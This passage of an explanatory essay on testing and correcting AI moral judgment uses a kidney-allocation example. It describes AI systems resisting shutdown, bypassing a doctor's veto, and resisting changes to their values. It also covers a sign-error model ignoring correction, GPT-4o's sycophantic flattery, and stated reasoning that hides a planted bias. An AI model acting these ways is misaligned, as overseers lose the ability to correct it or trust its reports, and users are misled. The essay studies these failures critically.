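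Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models know most of the relevant considerations and leave some out of a free answer. This seems right, but the test may be rather easy, since LLaMA 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%. A list also doesn't show which of its items, if any, led the model to its verdict.

### Cross-examining the choice of patient B

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, who wrote *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, designed a test of how well a model can defend its verdict, whatever the verdict is. It has four phases:

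1. A model reads a dilemma and gives a verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning it produced before the verdict from the justification it then gives the reader, and put each through the remaining phases.
2. Another model matches the argument to a known pattern. The main list has 13 patterns from the work of the philosopher Douglas Walton and his co-authors, such as argument from consequences and argument from an established rule. Each pattern has its own critical questions, which the matching model rewrites to fit the dilemma.
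3. The first model answers the critical questions.
4. Two judge models score each answer from 1 to 3 on criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier. They ask whether its claims are reasonable to believe, whether they bear on the conclusion, and whether together they give enough reason to accept it. The judges then score the defence as a whole.

Suppose the model says that B should get the kidney because B would gain 20 years of life and A only 12. This is an argument from consequences. The critical questions for that pattern ask how likely the consequences are, what the evidence for them is, and whether there are bad consequences to set against them. An exchange might go like this:

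| Critical question | The model's answer | Reasonable to believe | Relevant | Enough reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is B to live the extra 20 years? | Very likely, since B has waited patiently for a year | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| What is the evidence for the 20 years? | The hospital's estimate, given in the case | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| What harm would follow for A? | A may die waiting, but B gains eight more years than A would | 3 | 3 | 2 |

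B's patience is very weak evidence about B's survival. The last answer includes an admission of the harm to A but no explanation of why eight more years outweigh it. The researchers convert the scores of 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 0.5 and 1, so these nine scores average 0.78. The defence still counts as a failure, because a single 1 on the original scale is enough to fail it.

A model that chose A could do just as well on this test. It might cite a rule that whoever has waited longest goes first, and would then have to answer questions about the rule, such as whether this case is an exception. The test therefore favors neither Ruth nor Omar.

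Suppose the model had earlier weighed the value of a longer life against fairness to people who have waited, and had put the longer life first. Walton calls this pattern value-based practical reasoning. The model would then have defended its decision with a different kind of argument from the one it used to reach it, and the test would record the mismatch.

### When doubt counts as failure

The researchers tested nine models on 200 dilemmas in which neither option was clearly better. Two judges each scored two defences per model for each dilemma, which would have given 7,200 sets of scores. GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, which removed 400 of them, and refusals and processing errors removed 22 more. In the remaining 6,778, the judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because only 18.2% of the defences failed, and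 two judges who each failed that share at random would agree about 70% of the time.

Most defences survived the questions. Seven of the nine models failed 1% to 13% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 54.8% and Llama 3.3 failed 50.6%. Llama often ignored the required answer format, which may have lowered its scores. The weakest defences were about as long as the strongest but contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps" and more expressions of personal doubt. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of cases. They lost marks mostly for qualifying a claim after somebody questioned it.

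That isn't always a fault. Ruth gave up her rule about drinkers once she had thought about the climber, and most people would think better of her for it. In this test, the change would lower her commitment score, which the researchers leave out of the failure rate. It would quite possibly also lower her score for the defence as a whole, which they include. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one. They want future tests to include the people affected by a decision, who could accept or reject a concession.

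Among the eight models whose reasoning the judges could read, the justification often followed a different pattern from the reasoning. The rate ranged from 20.5% of dilemmas for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 42% for Llama 3.3. Argument from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications. The researchers suggest that models recast their arguments in whatever form is easiest to defend in a short answer. If they are right, an auditor who reads only the justifications will overestimate how much consequences mattered in the reasoning.

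Some of these mismatches may come from the labelling, though. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched every argument to its pattern, and the line between weighing values and weighing outcomes is not sharp. Having it label the same texts twice would show how often its labels change.

The models also defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications. This may be because people do not usually see the reasoning, so the model spells out trade-offs it would leave out of a polished reply. It may also be because a model defending its reasoning was given both texts, while a model defending its justification was given only the justification. In either case, when a company encrypts a model's reasoning, outsiders can question only the justification, which the models defended less well.

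### Changing details that should not matter

A good defence of one choice does not show that the model will make the same choice again. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave the same nine models three simulated jobs. In one, the model was an assistant at a financial company and had to choose between telling a customer which data the company collects and, as the company preferred, sending a link to its privacy policy. The researchers worded the situation in five ways without changing any morally relevant fact, and raised the sensitivity of the data in five steps. They ran each of the 25 versions 100 times.

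They looked for four kinds of consistency, which would mean the following for kidneys:

- Stability: rewording the case does not change how often the model picks B.
- Monotonicity: as the years B would gain increase, the model may switch from A to B, but it does not switch back.
- Decisiveness: the model makes nearly the same choice every time it gets the same case.
- Pareto viability: if everybody concerned prefers one option and the authorities permit it, the model picks that option.

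No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. Rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one action by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one job. Libert and colleagues connect this with *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), which found that models have trouble picking out the morally relevant features of a case amid irrelevant detail. Zhu and Lazar, though optimistic, also cite work in which incidental emotional context shifted models' judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

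This is strong evidence against treating one answer as a model's settled view. If a change of wording decides whether A or B gets the kidney, the hospital can't justify the result to either of them. Three scenarios are too few to rank the models, as Libert and colleagues say, but one large reversal is enough to make this point.

Decisiveness is harder to justify as a requirement. For a case in which the model picks B with probability p, the score is

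1 − 4p(1 − p)

A model that always picks the same patient scores 1. One that picks A 70% of the time, as the raters did, scores 0.16, and one that tosses a fair coin scores 0. Yet Nash's bargaining solution gave a fair coin toss for this same case. The researchers could reply that a model should recommend a lottery every time, which would count as fully decisive, and leave the hospital to run it. That seems better than having the model choose at random, because no patient could check the odds.

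Consistency also doesn't show which policy is right. In the financial job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always told the customer directly, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference 85% to 90% of the time. Yet their overall scores were 0.81 and 0.80. Libert and colleagues intended this, since they offer the four conditions as a minimum that any set of values would require. But a model that follows a policy firmly can become stubborn. Claude kept insisting on disclosure after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

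*VAL-Bench* (2025) tests whether a model's answers stay consistent when requests lean in opposite directions on a public controversy. A tester might ask a model why waiting time should decide who gets a kidney and then, in a separate conversation, why years of life gained should decide. A model with a stable view should express it in both answers. But a student preparing for a debate may want the best case for each side. If a model scores low because it supplies both, the score might reflect helpfulness more than a lack of settled values.

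*EigenBench* (2025) compares models by how well their answers follow a written constitution, without using human labels of right and wrong. The models judge one another's answers, and a model whose own answers do well gets more weight as a judge. The final scores are those you get back when you weight each judge by its score and average the judgments. This is a sensible way to use judges of unequal quality, but it depends on most of them being good. Suppose the constitution tells models to ignore age, but models P and Q favour young patients anyway while model R does not. P and Q give each other high marks and R low ones, so R has little influence over the result. Since leading models resemble one another in their grounds and their fitted utilities, shared faults like this are a real possibility.

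### A model trained to win arguments

If good arguments lead to good judgments, training a model to argue better should improve its moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind on a small language model, Gemma-4 4B, in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They took 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*, and used a logic program to check that in each one a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both.

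For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments based on an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then judged all 28 pairs of these arguments twice, once in each order. If its preferred argument changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training rewarded the arguments that won.

The model was a reasonable judge of arguments to begin with. On pairs of human-written arguments where it picked the same winner whichever came first, it agreed with people's ratings 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time where people had the clearest preference. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested its moral judgment on dilemmas, requests for advice and fables that it had not trained on.

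| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives advice indirectly | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whichever party is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was less sensitive to order. It was also more direct, using "must" and "should" more often and conceding less to the other side. But its judgment was no better. If Maya and Tom each asked it about their quarrel over the dialysis slot, it would be about as likely as before training to tell both of them they were right.

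De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict takes its premises from the user's question because that is the easiest source. If Maya writes that Tom stole her slot, the quickest way to a firm answer is to assume that he did. The researchers did not test this explanation, but another result fits it. Without any training, adding four chosen examples to the prompt cut order changes to 2.1% and siding with the storyteller to 26.8%, while acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%.

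The model wasn't consistent in everything it did. After training, its preference between two human-written arguments changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. A company that tested only the model's verdicts on dilemmas would have concluded that training had made the model more reliable.

The researchers tested one small model and ran each version of the training only once. Accuracy on fables fell by about three points. Two variants of the training, including one with dilemmas that did not come from novels, produced the same pattern. The experiment shows that consistency can improve without better judgment, though not that it usually does. It also supports Libert and colleagues' warning against using their four conditions as a reward in training, because a model could raise its score by becoming rigid. They want developers to use the conditions to check models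 instead.

### Reasons, causes and premises

All the tests of argument depend on a model's stated reasons, which may have little to do with how it reached its verdict. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* cites experiments in which researchers planted a bias in a model's prompt, and the model's written reasoning supported the biased answer without mentioning the bias. In the kidney case, a model might similarly pick B because the question described B second, then justify the choice with a fluent paragraph about years of life.

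Testers can expose a false reason by changing the case. If the model's stated reason for picking B is B's gain of 20 years of life, testers can cut that gain to 10 years, which is less than A's 12. If the model still picks B, years of life were not the whole reason. The choice could also depend on B's place in the question or on some other fact about B.

A hospital could also treat the stated reason as a commitment. Lawyers can hold a court to its published reasons in the next case without knowing what the judge was thinking. If the model's stated reason for giving B the kidney was the years gained, the hospital could require it to give years gained the same weight for the next two patients, or to explain the difference. The stated reason would then be useful even if it misdescribes how the model reached its first decision.

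Using models as judges is a separate weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the arguments to patterns and scored the defences, but it was also one of the nine models tested. GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences as a whole about as often as Claude did, so Claude does not seem to have scored its own defences unusually harshly or generously. But people reviewed only the 352 cases in which the two judges disagreed about failure. If both judges were wrong in the same way about what makes a good argument, this review would have missed it, so people should also review a sample of the cases in which the judges agreed.

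*Consistency Is Not Validity* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The small model classified 5.2% of its own original replies as accepting the user's framing, while a larger model from the same family classified 54.3% of them that way. Both rates increased after training, which makes the direction of the change believable. Neither percentage measures how often people would say that the model had accepted a dubious framing.

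A slaveholder who accepts all the facts and reasons consistently from terrible values could still satisfy careful judges. Henselmans and colleagues say their standard does not depend on any moral target, and they offer it as a filter for contradictions and false premises. It would not obviously catch the slaveholder's premise that the interests of enslaved people do not count.

Govier's criteria include whether a premise is reasonable to believe, and a judge could fail the slaveholder on that criterion. But doing so would require a moral judgment about who counts, and a judge model that had learned its values from other slaveholders might rate the premise as fully reasonable.

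## How can a diverging model be corrected, and when should it defer?

Finding a fault in a value model helps patients only if somebody can then change the model or overrule it. A hospital can retrain its model, go back to an earlier version, or let a doctor veto single decisions, but these work only if the model doesn't interfere. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls such a system corrigible, a term it takes from Soares and colleagues. A corrigible system cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. An incorrigible system is like an employee crafty enough to defeat every attempt to fire him.

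A program can behave like this without a survival instinct. If its only goal is to get kidneys to the patients it scores highest, being switched off would make it do worse at that goal, so it has a reason to keep itself running. One proposed remedy is to build models that are uncertain about their goal and get evidence about it from people.

### A doctor's veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies this remedy in a simple game. A machine considering an action can act without consulting the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the machine off. The machine tries to do what is valuable for the human, but it doesn't know how valuable the action is.

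In a hospital, the action might be to give the kidney to patient B, and a doctor might have the power to stop it. After a veto, the kidney goes to whoever is next under the old rules, which counts as 0. The model thinks there is a 60% chance that choosing B is 4 points better than that and a 40% chance that it is 5 points worse. If the doctor knows which is true and always decides correctly, the options compare as follows:

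- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4, because the doctor stops the action only when it would do harm.

The model therefore does best by waiting. More generally, if U is the unknown value of the action and E is the average over the model's beliefs, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. The inequality holds because the larger of U and 0 is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least the average of U and at least 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever the model thinks the action could be either good or bad.

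The veto is valuable because the person's decision to use it depends on U. A power cut that stopped half of all proposals at random would make waiting worth only 0.2, less than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore want a machine to treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence about what that person values.

Real doctors make mistakes. If the doctor makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

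(1 − e) × 0.6 × 4 − e × 0.4 × 5 = 2.4 − 4.4e

This is more than 0.4 until e reaches about 45%, so a model this unsure should defer even to a doctor who does only slightly better than a coin toss. A more confident model has much less reason to wait:

| Model's confidence that B is the better choice | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the doctor errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
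|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.96 | 45% |
| 90% | 3.10 | 3.19 | 12% |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.56 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the last row holds in general: a machine that is certain of the action's value should defer only to a perfectly rational human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a machine has less reason to let the human switch it off when it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human is irrational. Sometimes we don't want the machine to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

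The constant error rate is a simplification. In their own analysis, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the chance that the human approves an action is

1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more erratic human. With β at 2, the doctor approves B 88% of the time when B is the better choice and 8% of the time when B is worse. Waiting is again worth about 1.96. This suits careless slips better than prejudice, since a doctor who looks down on drinkers could be reliably wrong about patients for whom a great deal is at stake. If the model's beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

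σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is how steeply, on average, the human's approval rises with the action's value, and c is the chance that the human overrules the model's best guess. If approval tends to fall as value rises, s is negative, and no amount of uncertainty makes deferring worthwhile.

Designers can't just make a model as uncertain as possible, because one with no information about what doctors value would have no basis for choosing which patient to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, machines produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when they had more actions to choose from.

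### Learning enough to stop asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that in their game the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. A real model might have others. It could block the veto, study thousands of the doctors' past decisions, and then choose for itself. If its conclusions were right 95% of the time, this would be worth 2.4 − 4.4 × 0.05 = 2.18 by its own estimate. Waiting for a doctor who errs 10% of the time is worth 1.96, so the model would do better to bypass the doctor. It would also have a reason to avoid being shut down, so that it could act on what it learns later.

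Once a model has learned everything it can from people, the uncertainty that made it defer is gone, or nothing they do changes it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes how the institute raised it against the research agenda of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The group hopes to make AI safe by making it uncertain about human preferences.

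A model that learns what people value may still need a veto, because learning doesn't always lead to the truth. The model can be unsure about the wrong question. The essay describes a hypothetical AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. It could ask people about colours for years and never learn that they don't want the paperclips. A kidney model might similarly be unsure how to weigh years of life against waiting time but certain that nothing else matters. More observation may not lead the model to the right values either, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of planner and reward.

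*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a precise case in which observation stops short of certainty. On one account of a doctor's goal, B is the only good choice. On another, B and C are equally good. The model gives each account a 50% chance, and then the doctor chooses B. A perfectly rational doctor would always choose B on the first account and, if ties are broken at random, half the time on the second. The model's confidence in the first account rises to

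0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 67%

That choice cannot raise it any further, however rational the model assumes the doctor to be. If B were the only best choice on both accounts, the doctor's decision would give the model no evidence about which was right. The model would learn more if the doctor explained her choice, or made another choice on which the two accounts disagree.

### A plus sign instead of a minus

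The case for deference also assumes that the model has the right list of possible values. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what happens when a programmer gets this wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In it, a machine tries to maximise a human's reward but has to infer what that reward is.)

The numbers in Carey's abstract example can be applied to a kidney transplant. Half of the time, the patient's body will reject the kidney, and the doctor knows whether it will. The transplant is worth 2 points if the body accepts the kidney and −50 if it doesn't, while sending the kidney to someone else is worth 1. One model in ten has a sign error and values rejection at +54. This model rates the transplant higher in either case, so nothing the doctor tells it about rejection will change its decision.

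In 5% of cases, the model is faulty and the body rejects the kidney. These cases lower the hospital's average score by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points. Even if all the other cases scored the maximum of 2 points, they would add only 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the hospital loses points on average whatever the doctor says.

A shutdown command helps only if it is hard-coded so that the model always obeys it. If the model can choose whether to obey, the faulty model will carry on, because it assigns 0 to shutting down and at least 2 to carrying on. With a hard-coded command, the doctor can order the safe option and, if the model pursues the transplant anyway, order it to stop. This yields 1 point in the 90% of cases with a sound model and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

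The problem returns if the model can avoid the point at which the command works. Carey considers two rewards meant to prevent this. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes even a sound model shut down, so the hospital gets nothing from it. The second equals the reward the model would have expected from continuing, which Armstrong calls utility indifference. In the version Carey tests, this works if avoiding the command slightly lowers the model's expected reward but fails if avoiding it slightly raises that reward, perhaps because the model can use the button's hardware for something else.

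This doesn't refute the off-switch game theorem, which assumes that the machine's beliefs are sound. But people install a shutdown button for when other safeguards have failed, so the button shouldn't depend on them. Carey wants a small shutdown module whose code people can verify separately, and a model with no incentive to remove it, but he leaves open how to build such a model. He chose the 10% and the −50 to make the loss clear, so the example doesn't show how often such errors happen. It does show that a model can be uncertain in the way its designers intended and still ignore them.

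### When robots should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the downsides of making a model obey every order in case its assumptions are wrong. The study simulated a human who gives orders and makes mistakes, and compared a blindly obedient robot with robots that infer the human's values from the orders and then choose for themselves. Each choice was between ten actions that differed in ten features.

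When a robot's assumptions were right, it did better by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot that infers what the human wants from their orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. In the simulations, the inferring robot's advantage grew with experience while its obedience fell, until it followed an order only when it was the best available action. When the human was more erratic, the robot's eventual advantage was larger, but it took longer to learn.

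Missing features changed the result. For instance, a kidney model might score patients only by decades of life gained and number of dependents. Suppose one patient would gain one decade and has one dependent, a second has two of each, and a third has three of each. Whatever weights the model uses, the second patient can never score higher than both of the others. If a doctor orders the kidney for that patient, the model can only treat her choice as a mistake. But she knows that the other two patients' bodies would reject the kidney, and compatibility isn't among the model's features.

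In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than the blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the blindly obedient robot. Giving a model too many features is therefore safer than giving it too few.

Milli and colleagues favour a simple way for a robot to estimate a person's values, which is to pick the values under which the person's orders were most likely, without any prior beliefs about those values. Unlike the robot that would be best if all its assumptions were right, a robot using this method makes the same choices even if it misjudges how erratic the person is. It is also at least as obedient to the person's first order as any other robot that infers values.

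They use this last property to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen each ordered action after seeing only that order. If it would often have chosen differently, its list of features is probably incomplete, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were.

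Carey replies that the check can miss a different fault. A model might have a complete list of patient features but an incomplete description of its own actions. For example, it might record "give B the kidney" and "test B for compatibility, then give B the kidney" as one action. The doctor always orders the test first, so the model predicts her orders perfectly and passes the check. It then starts giving out kidneys without testing for compatibility.

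The simulations drew people's values at random, so they are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size in a hospital. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. That seems right for allocating kidneys, because a hospital can rarely be sure what its list of features leaves out.

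### Feedback on how to read feedback

A doctor's veto corrects one decision but leaves the list of features and the assumptions about human error unchanged. Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* proposes a kind of learning in which people could correct those too. By normativity he means correct behaviour, and his main example is language, where no speaker, text or grammar book is the final authority on what is correct. Children learn English from people who make mistakes and from rules that have exceptions, yet they learn to recognise mistakes, including their teachers'.

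For a value model, people would give feedback at several levels:

1. They judge answers. Ruth says that patient A should get the kidney. The model treats this as evidence of a certain strength, which later evidence can outweigh.
2. They judge the rules for judging answers. Omar says that the model's measure of success gives too much weight to years of life. If he is right, many of its past scores need to change.
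3. They say how to read feedback. Someone points out that Ruth's answers are less reliable just before lunch, or that when she calls a choice "weird" she sometimes means unusual and sometimes means wrong. The model can then reinterpret what she said last month.

The model can treat Ruth's judgment as evidence with a numerical weight. If it first gives A a 40% chance of being the right choice, the odds are 2 to 3. Counting her judgment as 3-to-1 evidence for A raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. If later evidence favours B by 4 to 1, the odds for A fall to 1 to 2, which means Ruth was probably mistaken. If the model had treated her judgment as certain, no later evidence could have changed the odds.

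People could also ask how the model should learn to interpret feedback, how it should learn that, and so on without end. Demski doesn't want to declare any level correct and stop there. Since people can give explicit feedback at only a few levels, he wants one learner that applies lessons from each level to the others. He also wants people to be able to criticise how a model reached an answer. If a model had worked out how to manipulate the doctor, it would help if people could mark that line of thought as wrong even if the kidney went to the right patient.

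In a simpler design, a separate supervisor would accept such criticism and adjust the rest of the system. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski objects that nothing would then oversee the supervisor. A commenter suggested a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts, changes the system accordingly and sometimes changes itself, but conceded that the component might accidentally remove its own ability to improve further. Demski thought the problem was solvable but harder than it looks, because the system's hypotheses would have to judge one another and even themselves.

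A model that can reinterpret feedback can also explain it away. If it can attribute Ruth's objection to hunger, it can do the same with every other objection. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski wants people always to be able to correct the system, but he also wants the system to be free to reinterpret everything they say. He suggests a design that takes human feedback literally at first and rules out candidate systems that violate it. The remaining candidates then help choose their successors, which can read the feedback less literally. He warns that a partly trained system could still ignore people on important matters where it is confident that they are mistaken. This is very close to the problem of fully updated deference.

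The selection method's safety guarantee weakens with each round. The method uses a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a set of options believed to be fairly safe, because the highest score may come from a flaw in the measure. If one option in 1,000 is catastrophic, picking from the top tenth can raise the risk to as much as one in 100. A second round raises that limit to one in ten, and a third removes the guarantee. Better judgment in each round might keep the actual risk low, but Demski has no proof of this and doubts that quantilizers are the right starting point. A hospital can still draw useful questions about any model from his list of requirements, such as whether anyone can correct the way the model interprets a complaint.

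### The update that flattered people

OpenAI had to correct GPT-4o in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This change and others had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

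OpenAI's account gives no weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 | Honest |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 | Flattering |

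Training starts to favour the other reply when the thumbs signal's weight passes about 43%, even though neither signal's scores for the two replies have changed.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before the launch found no problems, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The model broke OpenAI's Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test that would have revealed this before launch.

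The user trial could hardly have caught the fault, because it relied on much the same kind of approval that had helped cause the fault. If people enjoy flattery, a model that flatters them matches their clicks but diverges from what they would want if they thought about it. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

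The correction was quick. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. To reduce the harm, staff changed the system prompt late that night (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation). On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It said that volunteers might try some models before release and that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The promise about testers' impressions seems the most important, since their unease was the main warning before launch. It is also the hardest to keep, because somebody has to delay a product on a hunch when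 trials suggest that users like it.

### How Claude may disagree

The earlier version of GPT-4o was still available, and OpenAI reported no attempt by the updated model to prevent its own removal. Correction may not always be so easy. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) describes experiments in which some trained models resisted changes to their values.

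Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude tries to rule out such resistance while leaving Claude free to disagree with anyone, including Anthropic. Claude may raise objections, propose alternatives, or decline to help with something it considers sufficiently unethical, as a conscientious objector would. But it should not express disagreement through deception, sabotage, escape from monitoring, or resistance to shutdown and retraining. Anthropic wants Claude to give this restriction very high priority during the current period of AI development, generally above its broader ethical judgment.

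If Claude thought that a hospital's rules treated patient A unfairly, it could say so and refuse to draft the letter turning A down. It must not alter A's records so that the rules pick A, or pretend to accept new instructions while secretly following the old ones. Even open refusal can become a form of control if the hospital depends on Claude for every allocation, because repeated refusals might force it to change its rules. The hospital therefore needs another way to get the work done.

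This basis for deference differs from the one in the off-switch game, where a machine accepts a veto because it is unsure of its own judgment and becomes less willing as it grows more confident. Anthropic wants Claude's commitment not to resist oversight to hold without such uncertainty. Claude might be confident that resisting would be good, and might even be right, but the people overseeing it don't have the same evidence and need to be able to trust it anyway. Anthropic's reason is that imperfect training could give Claude mistaken values without Claude knowing. Anthropic accepts that Claude will hold back in some cases where resistance would have been good, and that the loss may not be small.

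The argument fits Carey's example, because the model with the sign error is perfectly confident. But Carey wanted a shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. Anthropic instructs and trains Claude to accept correction, but the same training process could fail to teach that too. So a company still needs controls outside the model, such as the ability to cut off the model's computing power.

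Mossakowski and Grass object to the wider approach of keeping AI under human control. They acknowledge that the constitution gives Claude some independence, but people still set the ultimate goals and make the final decisions. They think this limited independence would no longer be enough if an AI became a subject, with a continuing identity and norms of its own. People should then, in their view, loosen control gradually, as parents do, and eventually negotiate with the AI. The objection is a serious one if AI systems can have moral status. But one of their criteria for being a subject is a special authority about one's own mental states, and they accept that nobody can verify this from outside. The parenting analogy doesn't give the hospital a clear test for when to give up its veto.

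### Correcting a model into present mistakes

A correction can also make a model worse. In the earlier example with independent errors, the label was wrong in 95 of the 140 disagreements. If the hospital retrained the model to match every label, it would correct 45 errors and introduce 95 new ones. The model's error rate would rise from 5% to 10%, even as its measured agreement with people rose to 100%.

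When nearly everyone shares a mistake, as slaveholders did, the people who order a disagreeing model corrected will think they have removed a fault. The corrected model could then help keep the mistake in place, because people who consult it would hear their own opinion from a source that seems independent, and some of them would later become raters for the next model. *Learning Normativity* warns against treating human approval as a gold standard, which counts against retraining on approval alone.

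People who favour correction can answer that leaving the model uncorrected is no safer. A model with a sign error and a model with a moral insight both disagree with the doctor, and both may be completely confident. Until the hospital can tell them apart, it is reasonable to let the doctor's decision stand. This is a strong argument for letting people decide what happens to the kidney, but a much weaker one for changing the model's estimate. A veto leaves the model's score for B unchanged, so somebody can examine it later, whereas retraining changes the score and may remove the only sign of the dispute.

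A hospital could therefore accept every veto but, before retraining, check whether the disagreement came from false beliefs, missing context or one of the other possible causes. It could also keep the model's objections and the facts behind them. This matters for Claude as well, since permission to object achieves little if training has removed every view that people might find objectionable. OpenAI could undo its update in about a day because it still had the previous version. If a hospital also keeps its old models and records why it corrected each one, people who later change their minds about A and B can test whether the earlier model was right.

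## Who answers for what the model does?

Retraining the model may protect the next patient, but patient A has already lost the kidney to B. Accountability requires an explanation, a judgement against some standard, and consequences, and A's family can ask for all three. Yet everyone involved might have a good excuse if the hospital used the model as instructed, the engineers followed accepted methods, and nobody could have predicted that the model would score B higher by 0.40. It would then be hard to say whom the family should blame.

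### A lift that learned

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines will often leave us in this position. Matthias holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. With ordinary machines, we can use the instructions to decide who had control. If you burn down your house while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

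Instructions can't settle who answers for a machine that keeps changing. Matthias describes an office lift that studies traffic in the building and adjusts itself to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually reach the best overall waiting time, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so a mistake doesn't show that somebody built it badly. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of the harm they cause.

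Another of Matthias's examples is less convincing. A program checks tissue samples for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks this was the best the programmer could do, so nobody can fairly blame him for a false alarm. That may be right, but the programmer chose the trade-off knowing what it would cause, and a frightened patient can reasonably ask him to defend it. Similarly, nobody could foresee that the kidney model would pass over A, but its engineers could foresee that it would misjudge some unusual patients, and the hospital decided to use it anyway.

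### Four gaps in one hospital

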